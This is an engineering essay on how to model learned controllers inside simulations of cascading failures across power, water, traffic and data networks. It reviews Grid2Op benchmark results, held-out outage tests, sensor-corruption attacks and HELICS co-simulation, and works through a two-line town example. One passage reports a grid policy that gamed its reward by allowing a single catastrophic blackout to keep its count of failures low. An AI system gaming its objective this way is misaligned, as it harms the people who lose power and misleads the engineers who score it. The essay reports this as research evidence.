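# Representing Learned Controllers in Large Infrastructure Simulations When Their Behaviour in Unseen States Is Unknown

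## What a learned controller is and where it sits in an infrastructure model

Power, water, transport and communication networks depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread to the others. An infrastructure simulation is a computer model of several such networks together. Planners and grid companies use it to estimate how far a given failure would spread, such as how many homes would lose power and how long they would be without water. A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each one causes the next by shifting load onto another component or removing a service that component needs. The cascade estimate is the simulated size of a cascade, with its range or probability.

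A model of cascading failures in infrastructure has to include the devices that act while a failure spreads, as well as the wires and pipes. Most of these devices are simple. A protection relay, for example, disconnects a power line when the current passes a set limit, and a modeller can copy that limit into the code. But some controllers are now trained instead of programmed, so they have no written limit to copy. A learned controller, or policy, is a function, usually a neural network, that turns measurements of a system into control actions. It may work very well on days that resemble its training data, but cascades rarely happen on such days. A state outside the range of that data is called an unseen, or off-distribution, state, and usually nobody knows in advance what the policy will do there.

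### How a multi-sector simulation works

The model starts from components such as lines, substations, pumps and road segments, each with a capacity and a condition. Load redistributes within a network. For example, when a power line disconnects, its power immediately shifts to the remaining lines according to the electrical properties of each path. A line's loading, ρ, is its flow divided by its rating. When ρ exceeds 1, the line is overloaded and its relay will eventually disconnect it. The loss of a component is called a contingency. N-1 means the loss of any one component, and N-k means the loss of k components at once.

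*Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (Meyur, 2022) describes the simulation loop for a power grid. At each time step, the program solves for the state of the grid, works out which relays trip, and removes the lines and substations those relays disconnect, along with any substation left with no connections. It stops when the grid collapses or the time runs out, then counts the missing substations. Meyur solves the full alternating-current equations because the faster "DC" approximation ignores voltage problems that have brought down real grids. On a network the size of Britain's, the full equations take 18 times as long to solve as the approximation, according to *Network Topology Optimisation*, a survey by NESO, the British grid operator.

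Between networks the links are services: a pump needs electricity, and a grid control room needs data lines. Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, in *Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modeling of a System of Systems*, describe the standard way to write this down. Each infrastructure i gets an inoperability qᵢ, the share of its planned service that it fails to deliver, from 0 to 1. Then

q = Aq + c

where c is the damage from outside and each entry aᵢⱼ of the matrix A is the inoperability that a total failure of infrastructure j causes in infrastructure i. In their example, a total failure of infrastructure 2 takes away 60% of infrastructure 1, and a total failure of 1 takes away 30% of 2. A shock then knocks out 80% of infrastructure 2. Solving the two equations gives 98% inoperability for infrastructure 2 and 59% for infrastructure 1, so the feedback between them adds 18 points to the original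 damage. A dynamic version adds time steps and a recovery rate for each infrastructure, which the modeller takes from typical repair times (14 and 21 days in the example).

Clavijo Mesa and colleagues object that a fixed coefficient is unrealistic. A telephone network can run on backup units during a small power failure but stops working in a complete blackout, so they make the coefficient depend on how severe the disruption already is. The same objection applies to controllers. A model this coarse doesn't represent a controller separately. Its effects are included only in the coefficients, and if those come from past events, they describe the people or relays that were in charge then.

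Agent-based models go to the other extreme of detail. Every component or person is a separate object with its own rules, and the cascade is whatever results when they all act. Murali (2024), in *Resilient Infrastructure Network Scheduling*, models the water pipes and roads of Tampa, Florida, as 197 pipe segments and 249 road segments that can fail at random and can damage whatever lies beside them, while repair crews drive to the faults along the shortest route. A learned controller fits easily into a model like this, as one more object. (In reinforcement learning "agent" means the thing under training, so "policy" is the safer word for it.)

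System dynamics models represent a system as stocks, such as a maintenance budget or the number of pipes in poor condition, and flows that fill and drain them, rather than as individual components. Murali models finances this way. The budget limits how many repairs crews can make in a day, and the repairs change the stock of sound pipes. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues write that system dynamics gives insight into long-term change but lumps components together and needs a lot of calibration. Such a model either leaves out a controller that acts within seconds or represents it only as a change in some rate.

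In a model with enough detail, the learned controller runs after the program has computed the flows and before the relays trip. At each step it receives measurements and returns an action that changes the state, and the new state becomes its next input, forming a closed loop. Errors can compound in this loop because one poor action early in a disruption can push the system further from the training data, where the next action is likely to be worse. The loop also makes the time step matter. The speed-limit controllers on Interstate 24 near Nashville decide every 30 seconds, so a model that advances by the hour would skip 120 of their decisions at each step.

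### How engineers train a policy

Most learned controllers for infrastructure come from reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes such a controller for a heating network in a research factory in Darmstadt. The state is a list of measurements, such as storage temperatures, heat demand and energy prices. The action is one of three settings for each of four devices, which makes 81 combinations. The reward is one number, which is lower when energy and maintenance costs are higher, temperatures are further from the target or devices switch more often. Training runs the policy through one simulated week after another and adjusts its neural network so that actions with a high reward become more likely.

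Nearly all of this happens in a simulator, so the policy learns mainly from the conditions the simulator produces. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes eight controllers for Interstate 24 that were trained on seven miles of simulated highway with one busy on-ramp and a two-hour rush. The resulting policy still did well when tested on 17 miles with several bottlenecks and different shares of drivers obeying the limits. A policy can therefore work outside the exact conditions of its training. However, all of those tests involved traffic jams, so they don't show how the policy would behave during an evacuation or on a night when half the sensors have no power.

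Most learned grid operators train in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator built by the French grid operator RTE. In the experiments of *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), a run lasts at most 200 time steps and ends early if overloads bring the grid down. Such training omits by design the states that follow a collapse, when some districts have lost power and others still have it, and these states bear directly on cascades.

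In imitation learning, engineers collect examples of good decisions, from human operators or a slow optimisation program, and train a neural network to reproduce them without trial and error. NESO describes neural networks that learn from the outputs of classical optimisers and then predict good grid configurations without solving the equations again. The method's appeal is its speed. Its training covers only the states in the examples, whereas reinforcement learning also covers states that the policy reaches through its own mistakes. NESO lists drawbacks of both methods, including fragility when the grid changes and more variable accuracy on unseen data.

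### Which learned controllers run real infrastructure in 2026

A few learned controllers already operate real infrastructure. On Interstate 24, 67 of them have set speed limits since March 2024. Zhang and colleagues count about 35 million decisions in the first six months, with safety guards overriding the policy as little as 2% of the time. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its reinforcement-learning controllers directly run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained them in a simulator of the plant, then connected them to the existing control system, whose safety functions remain in place.

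The Swiss grid operator, Swissgrid, put an AI tool into operation between January and May 2025. According to Swissgrid (2026), the tool predicts the gap between generation and consumption, chooses the cheapest balancing energy and activates it automatically, while operators regularly check the results. Swissgrid's account does not show how much of this is learned and how much is ordinary optimisation.

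Rerouting power by switching lines is at an earlier stage. NESO interviewed six vendors and nine grid companies and found that automated tools for it were confined to test environments or limited support in control rooms, and that only a handful of companies were in the early stages of using machine learning. There is at least one exception, at lower voltages. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that on 12 June a reinforcement-learning system being piloted in one Chinese county, Xinchang, halted hydropower units and changed the operation of five lines when solar output surged.

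The remaining work on learned grid controllers is research. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, built with transmission companies, in which several learned controllers share a simulated grid. LF Energy, a Linux Foundation project, hosts open-source grid policies meant to advise operators, who still make the decisions. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) cites safety constraints, the amount of training data the method needs, and the demand for reliable behaviour in rare but critical contingencies as reasons for caution. A study of today's transmission grid can therefore mostly model human operators, perhaps with a learned adviser. A study that includes a highway, a gas plant or the balancing market may already need a learned policy.

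*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four ways to divide control of critical infrastructure between people and automation: full automation, for tasks such as millisecond load balancing where people are too slow; automation with a supervisor who can step in; mandatory human approval before each action; and human command, where people set the goals and limits. If a person must approve the policy's actions, a model that includes the policy but not that person represents a different system.

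On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly one-third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and traffic signals went dark. Waymo programs its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they handled 7,000 of them successfully, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Occasionally, though, a car requests a confirmation check before it proceeds. With so many signals out, these requests overwhelmed the company, as Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported, and taxis stopped in the road with traffic backing up behind them. Waymo eventually directed the fleet to pull over. The four-way-stop rule was sensible for a single car, but a simulation built on it would have sent the taxis through the junctions and missed the jam.

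### Three reasons why the behaviour is unknown

"Nobody knows what it will do" covers three situations, and they call for different work.

The modeller may have the network but not have evaluated it in the states that matter. Zhang and colleagues published the Interstate 24 algorithm, along with recorded data from a typical morning peak. Each controller takes only five inputs: speed and occupancy (the share of time that vehicles cover the sensor) at two places, and the speed limit chosen by its downstream neighbour. Twenty values for each of the four sensor readings and five possible speed limits give 800,000 cases, which a laptop can easily evaluate. Tabulating a controller's behaviour becomes harder as the number of inputs grows, and it is impossible for a policy that takes thousands of measurements from a national grid.

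In other cases, the modeller doesn't have the network because the vendor keeps it secret. Lademann and colleagues note that manufacturers often do not release detailed information about their controllers' logic, which was a problem even for people who had the equipment in their own factory. Yokogawa defines its kind of AI as able to handle, "to a certain extent", situations that it has not met before, but a modeller needs to know that extent to estimate a cascade. Asking the operator may not help either. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

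Finally, the policy may change before the disruption arrives. Swissgrid improves its tool "on an ongoing basis". Lademann and colleagues expect that new components or a new pricing model in a plant may require retraining the controller. After the San Francisco outage, Waymo announced a software update for its whole fleet, so even a perfect copy of the earlier software would soon have been out of date. More access or computing power would not solve this problem, because the future policy does not exist yet.

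A single controller can fall under all three. Its behaviour in the meantime is an open question. Sharma and Pursiainen suggest that automated systems in truly novel conditions may fail to act, fall back on brittle routines, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically.

### Three ways to put the controller in the model

A modeller can run the policy itself, with the trained network computing an action from the simulated state at every step. The modeller can instead run a surrogate, which is a simpler model, such as a rule or a decision tree, fitted to imitate the policy. A third option is to use a behaviour envelope, a set guaranteed to contain every action the controller could take in a given set of states. The modeller then computes the cascade for the whole envelope or for the worst action in it.

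The modeller's access to the controller limits how they can represent it. Running the policy requires the trained network, and a surrogate requires at least a record of inputs and outputs. An envelope can be based on the physical limits of the equipment alone, which hold even if the policy is secret or its owner retrains it next year.

### A town on two power lines

A small invented case is enough to compare them. A town gets its electricity through two lines rated at 50 MW each, which share the demand equally. Line loading is therefore the same on both:

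ρ = demand / 100 MW

If ρ stays above 1, one of the overloaded lines trips. The other then has to carry the whole demand and trips as well, so the town loses power. A grid company would not accept this design, because the town cannot survive an N-1 contingency at any demand above 50 MW. The example uses it to keep the cascade to two steps.

A learned controller can prevent the overload by disconnecting some customers, anywhere from 0 to 40 MW of them, before a line trips. When ρ is above 1 it must disconnect

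100(ρ − 1) MW

to bring the loading back to 1. At a demand of 105 MW, for example, that is 5 MW. Engineers trained the controller on demand between 60 and 110 MW, and the policy that came out disconnects

100·max(0, ρ − 1) − 150·max(0, ρ − 1.1) MW

limited to the range 0 to 40. Functions of the form max(0, x) are the usual building blocks of neural networks, so this is a real network, if a tiny one, with two units.

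Up to 110 MW the second term is zero and the policy disconnects exactly the right amount. Above 110 MW the second term begins to subtract from that amount, which no number of tests on the training range will detect. The figure of 150 is arbitrary, because the policy would fit the training data equally well if the second term were absent or made the controller disconnect far too much.

Then comes the disruption. A neighbouring substation fails, operators switch its load over to the town's lines, and demand becomes 120 MW.

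The town also has a water pumping station with a tank that holds six hours' supply. A blackout lasts ten hours and stops the pumps. Controlled disconnection keeps them running, however many megawatts the controller cuts. The cascade estimate for the town therefore consists of the load lost in megawatts and the hours without water.

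## How learned grid operators behave in outages they were not trained on

Tests within the training range cannot reveal a flaw like the one in the town's controller, so a modeller needs evidence from states left out of training before choosing a representation. Research on learned grid operators is a good example of how to collect it. Many research groups train these operators in the same simulator, Grid2Op, and a few have tested them on outages that were not in the training. The main experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so their results apply to controllers of that generation, but the same method can be used to test newer ones.

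### The Grid2Op benchmark

Grid2Op simulates a transmission grid in five-minute steps. At each step the policy receives the grid's connections, line flows, generation and demand, and returns an action. It can disconnect or reconnect a line, change the output of generators, use any batteries on the grid, or split a substation. A substation in Grid2Op normally has two busbars, the conductors to which lines, generators and customers connect. Moving some of these connections to the second busbar turns one junction into two, which reroutes power at almost no cost. Most research focuses on this kind of action because there are too many possible arrangements for conventional optimisation.

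*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), describes the rules of the simulation. A line whose loading ρ stays above 1 for a few steps disconnects automatically and cannot be reconnected for the next ten steps. The policy may change one substation and one line per step. The run ends if any customer or generator loses its connection, so policies are usually scored on how long, or on how many days, they keep them all connected.

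All 22 published grid operators that van der Sar and colleagues reviewed also use hand-written rules. The most common rule calls the policy only when the load on the most heavily loaded line passes a threshold, typically around 0.95 of the line's limit. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on Grid2Op, reports results with and without this rule. On a grid with 14 substations, one common learning method kept the grid running for 7% of a month without the rule and 86% with it. For a stronger method, the figures were 74% and 99%. A modeller who has the neural network but not its rules therefore has a different controller from the one that runs the grid.

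### Holding out whole outages

Engineers usually test a policy on days kept out of training. Demand and wind differ on those days, but the same lines fail, so the test gives little information about unfamiliar outages. Engineers can fix this by holding out whole contingencies, training the policy with some lines failing and testing it with others.

De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, tested learned operators on outages left out of training, using the 14-bus grid, a standard test system with 14 substations and 20 lines. They trained neural networks to imitate an expert program that simulates the available actions and picks the one that minimises the highest line loading. The program takes about 0.7 seconds per decision, and the simplest network takes less than a thousandth of a second. The training examples came from the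 intact grid and six versions of it, each with one line out. They left two more versions, each missing a different line, out of the training. They trained five copies of each network from different random starting points so that the result would not depend on a single lucky run.

Their first score is how often the network chooses the same action as the expert. A plain network, in which every measurement feeds into every unit, matched the expert on 79.2% of its training examples, 76.6% of examples from new days with familiar outages, and 34.7% of examples from the two outages held out of training. The match rate fell by less than 3 points on new days and by a further 42 on new outages, so a tester who varied only the days would have missed nearly all of the loss.

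A graph network did much better, matching the expert 78.5% of the time on familiar outages and 65.1% on the held-out ones. In this network, each line end, generator or customer exchanges numbers only with the elements it connects to, or could connect to by switching busbars. It probably did better because a missing line changes only a few links in the graph, whereas a plain network receives a combination of inputs it has never processed. Graph networks that de Jong and colleagues trained on the two held-out outages reached 80.7%, so these outages were not unusually hard to learn.

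Accuracy is an open-loop score, because the network's choice does not affect the next state it receives. For the second score, de Jong and colleagues connected the networks to the simulator and had them control the grid for a day at a time. Twice a day, a program disconnected a randomly chosen line for four hours. The score is the share of days the grid survived.

| Controller | Matches expert, familiar outages | Matches expert, held-out outages | Days completed, familiar outages | Days completed, held-out outages |
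|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | – | – | 46.6% | 54.2% |
| Expert program | – | – | 81.8% | 86.3% |
| Plain network | 76.6% | 34.7% | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| Graph network | 78.5% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Graph network trained on the held-out outages | – | 80.7% | – | 92.7% |

### Why accuracy and outcome come apart

The plain network disagreed with the expert in almost two-thirds of the held-out states and still completed 84% of the days, partly because disagreeing with the expert is often harmless. Several actions may relieve an overloaded line, but only the expert's is scored as correct. De Jong and colleagues found signs of this even in familiar outages. A graph network matched the expert 93% of the time when the most similar example in the data had the same expert action, but only 44% of the time when that example had a different one. This suggests that the expert's choices in near-identical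 situations were partly arbitrary.

The two scores also count different things. One difficult day can produce many unusual states, so a policy may choose dozens of "wrong" actions but lose only that day. The accuracy score covers only states in which some line's loading was above 0.97, because below that level a rule makes every controller do nothing. In the closed-loop test, a line is out for only eight hours a day, so the policy operates an intact grid most of the time.

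The plain network completed 86.3% of days on familiar outages and 83.7% on held-out ones. This small fall understates its decline, because the held-out outages happened to be easier. The expert and a policy of doing nothing both completed more days on them. One way to correct for this is to compare lost days with the number that doing nothing would lose. The plain network prevented 74% of those losses on familiar outages and 64% on held-out ones, while the graph network prevented 77% and 74%.

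Comparing two graph networks of the same design measures the effect of unfamiliar outages more directly. On the two held-out outages, the network trained on them lost 7.3% of days, while the network not trained on them lost 12.0%, about 65% more. This may slightly overstate the effect, because the first network trained only on those two outages and could specialise.

Misreading either score can lead a modeller to a serious error. A modeller who takes 34.7% as the chance that the controller works in an unseen outage will predict collapse on most days, but collapse occurred on 16% of them. Treating the 2.6-point fall in days completed as the full effect of unfamiliar outages leads to too few predicted collapses. De Jong and colleagues also discarded every day on which the expert failed, so neither the training data nor the accuracy score includes states from those days, and a cascade model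 needs those states.

The town shows the same problem on a small scale. At a demand of 120 MW, its controller must disconnect 20 MW. If one controller disconnects 30 MW, customers lose 10 MW more than necessary, but the lines hold and the pumps keep running. If another disconnects 19 MW, it is wrong by only 1 MW, but ρ stays at 1.01, so both lines trip. The town then loses all 120 MW and, once the tank is empty, goes without water for four hours. A score based on average error would rank the second controller well above the first.

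### Faulty measurements

A few badly timed mistakes can do more damage than many random ones. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a learned operator of the 14-bus grid by corrupting only the measurements it received. This differs from testing it in an unseen outage, but it matters in a multi-sector model, where a power failure or a broken data link can disable sensors while the controller keeps running.

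They define robustness as the ability to maintain performance while the corruption lasts. Their measures include the reward, the number of steps before the grid fails, how many actions change, and how similar each new action is to the original. Resilience concerns recovery, so they measure how far performance falls and how long it takes to fall and to recover.

Random faults in the readings did little damage. Some readings dropped to zero and others were wrong by a random factor, for half an hour on average. Even when a new fault arrived at four out of five steps, the grid survived for more than 90% of its normal time, although the policy changed 27 actions per 1,000 steps and the new actions had almost nothing in common with the old ones. Tjhay and colleagues then trained a second program to choose the timing and form of each fault that would do the most damage. Under these faults, the policy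 changed 53 actions per 1,000 steps, and survival time fell below 30% of normal.

The grid also took much longer to return towards its undisturbed state under the trained attacker. Compared at each step with an undisturbed run, it took about a day on average to get from its greatest difference to its closest match after random faults, and more than three and a half days under the trained attacker. The corruption continued throughout, so these are not recovery times after a repair, but they show that a controller's mistakes can leave the grid in an altered state for much longer than the six hours that the town's water tank lasts.

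Neither random nor hostile corruption represents the faults in a real disruption well. A flood, for example, disables all the sensors in one district at once. A modeller could repeat the same measurements with the faults that the communications part of the model produces.

### Learned control changes how a grid fails

A cascade model needs data on the grid's state when it fails, as well as on how often it fails. In *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) collected 39,635 failures on a simulated grid with 118 substations, where a program attacks lines during the run. They compared three controllers. The first does nothing, and the second is a learned policy with added rules that acts when a line's loading reaches 0.95. The third extends that policy by searching for better overall arrangements of the grid once loading passes 0.85.

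Each controller ran 1,662 week-long scenarios ten times. Doing nothing failed in 99% of the runs, and the two active controllers failed in about 70%. Lehna and colleagues then clustered the failures by how the grid had changed between the start of the run and the last step before failure. They found five groups, and the two largest clearly separate the controllers.

When the controller did nothing, 56% of failures were in the group with disconnected power lines and 10% were in the group with a changed topology (many substations had a new arrangement). For the two active controllers, 12% of failures were in the disconnected-lines group, while 61% and 58% were in the changed-topology group. Over the same number of runs, failures with disconnected lines fell from 9,225 to about 1,400, while changed-topology failures rose from 1,573 to about 7,000.

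The condition of the grid just before failure is more worrying for a modeller. On average, the disconnected-lines group had nearly four lines out and a highest loading of 1.43, while the changed-topology group had less than one line out and a highest loading of 1.03, with five or six substations rearranged. A grid in the second group looks almost healthy five minutes before it fails. Many cascade studies begin by removing lines from a grid in its normal arrangement, which would be the wrong starting point for most failures under these two controllers.

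The groups describe conditions, though, not causes. A controller that rearranges substations will usually have rearranged some by the time the grid fails, whatever the cause. The scenarios also came from the training environment, so the failures happened in conditions fairly similar to those in training. About a tenth of the failures (4,057) followed an attack on one particular line. Lehna and colleagues consider failure certain after that attack, because the remaining lines cannot carry the demand and Grid2Op gives the controller no way to disconnect customers. They treat this as a design error in the benchmark, and it would distort any estimate that counted those failures against the controller.

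The reward that engineers choose for training also affects how a grid fails. In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peter and Korkali (2024) found that a policy trained mainly to keep the number of cascading failures low would often allow one catastrophic failure, which kept the count low by blacking out the grid before more failures could accumulate. They chose to reward survival instead, which also greatly reduced cascading failures. A modeller should therefore ask what reward the engineers used and measure a cascade by the load lost, because a worse blackout can involve fewer failed components.

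### Tests that are too hard or too easy

The choice of outages in a test can matter more than the choice of policy. Van der Sar and colleagues ran several controllers on the 14-bus grid for about four weeks of simulated time, first undisturbed and then with an opponent, a program that disconnects lines. Undisturbed, a policy trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method survived 87% of the time steps. With the opponent it survived 4.7%, a little over a day. Training against the opponent raised this only to 5.7%. An expert program that searched through the possible actions completed every undisturbed run, but against the opponent it also completed none and survived 9% of the steps.

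If an exhaustive search also fails, the test provides little information about the policy. Van der Sar and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with a more balanced opponent, because de Jong and colleagues had found that losing certain lines makes this grid almost impossible to operate. These outages are the simplest to model, because the grid collapses whatever the controller does, so the controller's behaviour hardly affects the estimate.

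The opponent also changed the ranking of the policies. Among six choices of input, a policy that received only line loadings survived the most steps when undisturbed, 96%, but had the worst result against the opponent. Limiting a policy to nine actions lowered its undisturbed survival from 87% to 56% but helped slightly under attack. The differences under attack were about one percentage point or less, which is too small to establish which policy is best in a crisis, but the results do show that good performance on ordinary days is a poor guide to performance in a crisis.

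Peter and Korkali report a far more favourable result on a 14-bus grid. Their controller uses one policy in normal conditions and another when any line's loading passes a threshold. They tested it by simulating every possible combination of k lost lines, a method called N-k screening. The grid has 20 lines, so there are 20 single losses, 190 pairs and 15,504 sets of five. They also raised the load on the grid by 25% and added an opponent that disconnects heavily loaded lines.

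In Peter and Korkali's test, the grid without a controller scored 70.2 after losing one line, 37.5 after two and 0.9 after five. With the controller, it scored 95.1, 99.0 and 99.1. This is good evidence that a learned controller can help a great deal in severe outages, and modellers can copy the thorough method of screening all combinations. But the controller's scores rise as more lines are lost, even though the grid should become harder to run, which suggests that the score reflects something besides the difficulty of the outage. Peter and Korkali compare the controller only with doing nothing, a much weaker baseline than an expert program. They also don't state that they kept the tested outages out of training, so the controller may have already seen those states. Cascades were extremely rare in their test because the grid without a controller often failed in a single step.

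A fair test needs a lower and an upper reference point. The lower one is the result of doing nothing. The upper one is the result of an expert program with time to search, or of a policy trained on the held-out outages, as in de Jong and colleagues' experiment. If the policy's owner won't retrain it with some outages removed, the modeller can at least ask which outages it was trained on and test it on others.

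### What 14 and 118 substations leave out

Results on the smallest grid don't carry over to larger ones. Marchesini and colleagues trained the same methods on several grids, with a 48-hour computing limit. The best policy kept the 14-bus grid running for 99% of a month. On the grids with 118 substations, the best result was 28%, or about eight days. Longer training might raise that figure, as might a better choice of actions, since these policies could choose among only 50 of the more than 70,000 substation arrangements on the large grid. A real transmission grid has hundreds or thousands of substations.

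The most serious limitation for cascade estimates is that a run ends at the first lost connection, so one village without power counts the same as a national blackout. "Days completed" can therefore help to estimate the probability that a disruption gets out of control, but not how many megawatts are lost or for how long. A modeller can move the policy into a simulator that continues past that point, but the policy was not trained on any of the states that follow. The town's controller would not fit in Grid2Op, because its only action is to disconnect customers.

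Van der Sar and colleagues explain that the simulator also handles voltage and the balance between generation and demand, so the policy has to deal only with overloaded lines. A learned operator's good record in Grid2Op is therefore no evidence of how well it would handle disruptions that start with voltage problems.

Marchesini and colleagues list other differences between the benchmark and real grids. The demand and generation data are realistic but synthetic. The benchmark disconnects random lines, whereas grid companies check the loss of every component. It lets an overloaded line run for a few steps and then disconnects it, whereas real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating. Real substations also limit which elements can move to which busbar. Some of these differences make the benchmark harder than reality and others make it easier, so a modeller cannot simply scale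 its results up or down.

All these tests also execute the policy's actions automatically, whereas in the use that Tjhay and colleagues describe, a human dispatcher decides whether to accept each recommendation, ask for more information or look for another action. The dispatcher might reject the policy's worst suggestions, or might accept them under the pressure of sounding alarms.

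## Running the trained policy inside the simulation

A trained network run inside the simulation returns the action it would return in the field for the same inputs, so the modeller doesn't have to guess how the policy behaves. Supplying those inputs is the hard part, especially in a disruption, when the simulator itself may be wrong.

### Connecting the policy to the simulator

The modeller first needs a file containing the network's structure and weights that the simulation can load, along with any rules around the network, such as the loading threshold below which it is not called. Most trained networks run in Python, while many grid simulators do not. *Development of Deep Reinforcement Learning Co-Simulation Platforms for Power System Control* (Tu, Fan and colleagues) describes four ways to run the policy and the grid model together. One keeps both in Matlab, another compiles the grid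 model into a library that Python calls directly, and the other two link Python to a real-time simulator over a network connection. The main reason to compile is speed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Inverter Control*, Das, Vu and colleagues (2024) compiled their model because a detailed model of an inverter, the device that connects solar panels or batteries to the grid, needs about 20,000 steps per simulated second.

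Next, the modeller rebuilds the policy's input, the observation vector, from the simulator's variables. The order, units and scaling must match those used in training. A network accepts any list of numbers of the right length, so a mistake here produces no error message. The town's policy takes ρ as input, which is 1.2 at a demand of 120 MW. If the modeller passes in 120, the formula gives −5,935 MW, the lower limit raises this to 0, and the controller disconnects nobody. The same mistake at 90 MW also gives 0, which is correct at that demand, so a test on an ordinary day would not catch it.

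A policy's inputs may be calculated differently from what their names suggest. Abiala, Sang and Gerdes (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning versus Optimization for Optimal Transmission Switching*, trained a policy to lower generation costs on a 24-bus grid by opening lines. It has 40 inputs: the demand level, the number of lines it may open, and the loading of each of the 38 lines. These loadings come from a separate calculation that assumes every line is in service. After an outage, a modeller who supplies the actual loadings gives the policy a kind of input it never trained on. Repeating the original calculation represents the policy faithfully, but gives it no information about the outage. The modeller can check the embedded copy by obtaining recorded observations and actions from the policy's owner and confirming that the copy returns the same actions.

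Many policies output a probability for each action, or a mean and a spread, and choose at random from that distribution during training to try different actions. After training, engineers often use the most probable action instead, and Abiala and colleagues evaluated their policy with its mean action. This choice can change a cascade. Their policy gives each line a signal between 0 and 1 and opens the line if the signal is below 0.5. If the mean signal is 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean action always opens the line, but a random draw leaves it closed about 31% of the time. The modeller should choose actions the same way the installed controller does and, if it chooses at random, simulate each disruption many times.

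The modeller also needs to translate the policy's outputs into simulator commands. Grid2Op has one command that sets a line to connected or disconnected and another that reverses its current status. If a relay has already disconnected the line, the second command tries to reconnect it, so a modeller who translates that command as "disconnect" gets the opposite of what the policy chose. Simulators may also alter a command. Grid2Op has a setting that reduces some requests to batteries and renewable generators when the full request is physically impossible. The modeller should therefore record both the command the policy requested and the one the simulator carried out.

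The order of events within a time step matters because the relays and the policy both respond to an overload. Grid2Op takes the policy's action, loads the new demand and generation, and solves for the flows. If its emulated relays then disconnect any lines, it solves again until no more lines trip. The policy receives the new state only after this process ends, so several lines can fail between two of its decisions. In the town, the relays trip a line only if the overload lasts, which gives the controller time to act. If the simulation ran the relays first and they tripped at once, the whole town would lose power even with a perfect controller.

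If there are several controllers, the modeller also has to decide whether they act simultaneously or in turn. The program in *Adversarial Resilience Learning* (2018) runs them in turn and recalculates the grid's state after each one, so the second controller responds to what the first has done. If they act simultaneously, they may all respond to the same overload and overcorrect it.

Finally, measurements take time to arrive and commands take time to carry out. The simplest way to represent these delays is to hold each measurement and command in a queue for as many simulation steps as its delay lasts. A delay that is harmless in normal operation can matter in a cascading failure if a relay trips before the command takes effect.

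### The town's policy at 120 MW

At a demand of 120 MW, ρ is 1.2, and the town's policy disconnects

100 × 0.2 − 150 × 0.1 = 20 − 15 = 5 MW

It needed to disconnect 20 MW. The remaining 115 MW puts 57.5 MW on each line, so both trip. The town loses all 120 MW and has no water for four hours, the same result as without any controller.

This calculation uses the policy as the engineers trained it. Its ρ comes from customers' demand, which stays at 120 MW however many customers the policy disconnects, so the policy repeats the same 5 MW decision at every step. Suppose a modeller instead connects the input to the measured flow on the lines and treats each action as a further cut. The policy then cuts 5 MW, 7.5 MW and 7.5 MW in turn, which reduces the flow from 120 MW to 115 MW, 107.5 MW and finally 100 MW. If the lines hold for these three decisions, the estimated loss falls from 120 MW to 20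 MW, and the town keeps its water. Both versions cut the same total at every demand up to 110 MW, so tests on the training range cannot show which one is right.

The estimate is also very sensitive to the simulated demand. At 110 MW the policy cuts 10 MW and the lines hold, but at 111 MW it cuts 9.5 MW instead of the 11 MW needed, and the whole town loses power. If the simulation overstates the load transferred from the neighbouring substation by 10 MW, it predicts a blackout that would not happen, even though it runs the real policy.

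### Joining several simulators with HELICS

A multi-sector model often needs separate programs for the grid, the water network, the data links and the policy. Co-simulation runs these programs together. *HELICS* (Hardy, Palmintier and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source co-simulation tool from three US national laboratories. Each program repeatedly requests the next time at which it needs to run, reads its inputs when HELICS grants a time, updates its own model, and sends its results to the others.

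HELICS lets a program advance to a given time only when no other program could still send it data from before that time. This allows a model with one-second steps to work with one that has one-hour steps. HELICS can grant a time earlier than requested if new data arrive. If the policy's program requests 12:05 and the grid program sends a new voltage at 12:02, the policy's program may resume at 12:02. It should update its stored measurements at early grants but run the policy only at its normal decision times, because running it at every grant would make it act more often than the real controller does.

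In HELICS, programs that request the same time run in parallel, and by default each receives the others' results only at the next iteration or time step. The grid may therefore respond to the policy's action one step late, even if no one intended the delay. HELICS has a setting that makes one program wait until the others have finished. It also lets programs exchange results repeatedly at the same simulated time until the results converge. The policy should usually make only one decision during these exchanges, because a real controller does not act several times in an instant.

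Programs can exchange data as values or as messages. A value, such as a voltage, represents a physical connection and remains until a new one replaces it. A message, such as a sensor reading or a control signal, has a sender, a destination and a delivery time. The modeller can delay messages by a fixed or random amount, drop them at random, or pass them through a communications simulator for more detail. *Simulation-Integrated Distributed Optimal Power Flow for Unbalanced Power Distribution Systems* (2022) describes how HELICS links controllers in Python, an electricity network simulated in GridLAB-D and a data network simulated in NS-3. A study of cascades between power and communications should send the policy's measurements as messages, because a failure in the data network can then delay or remove them.

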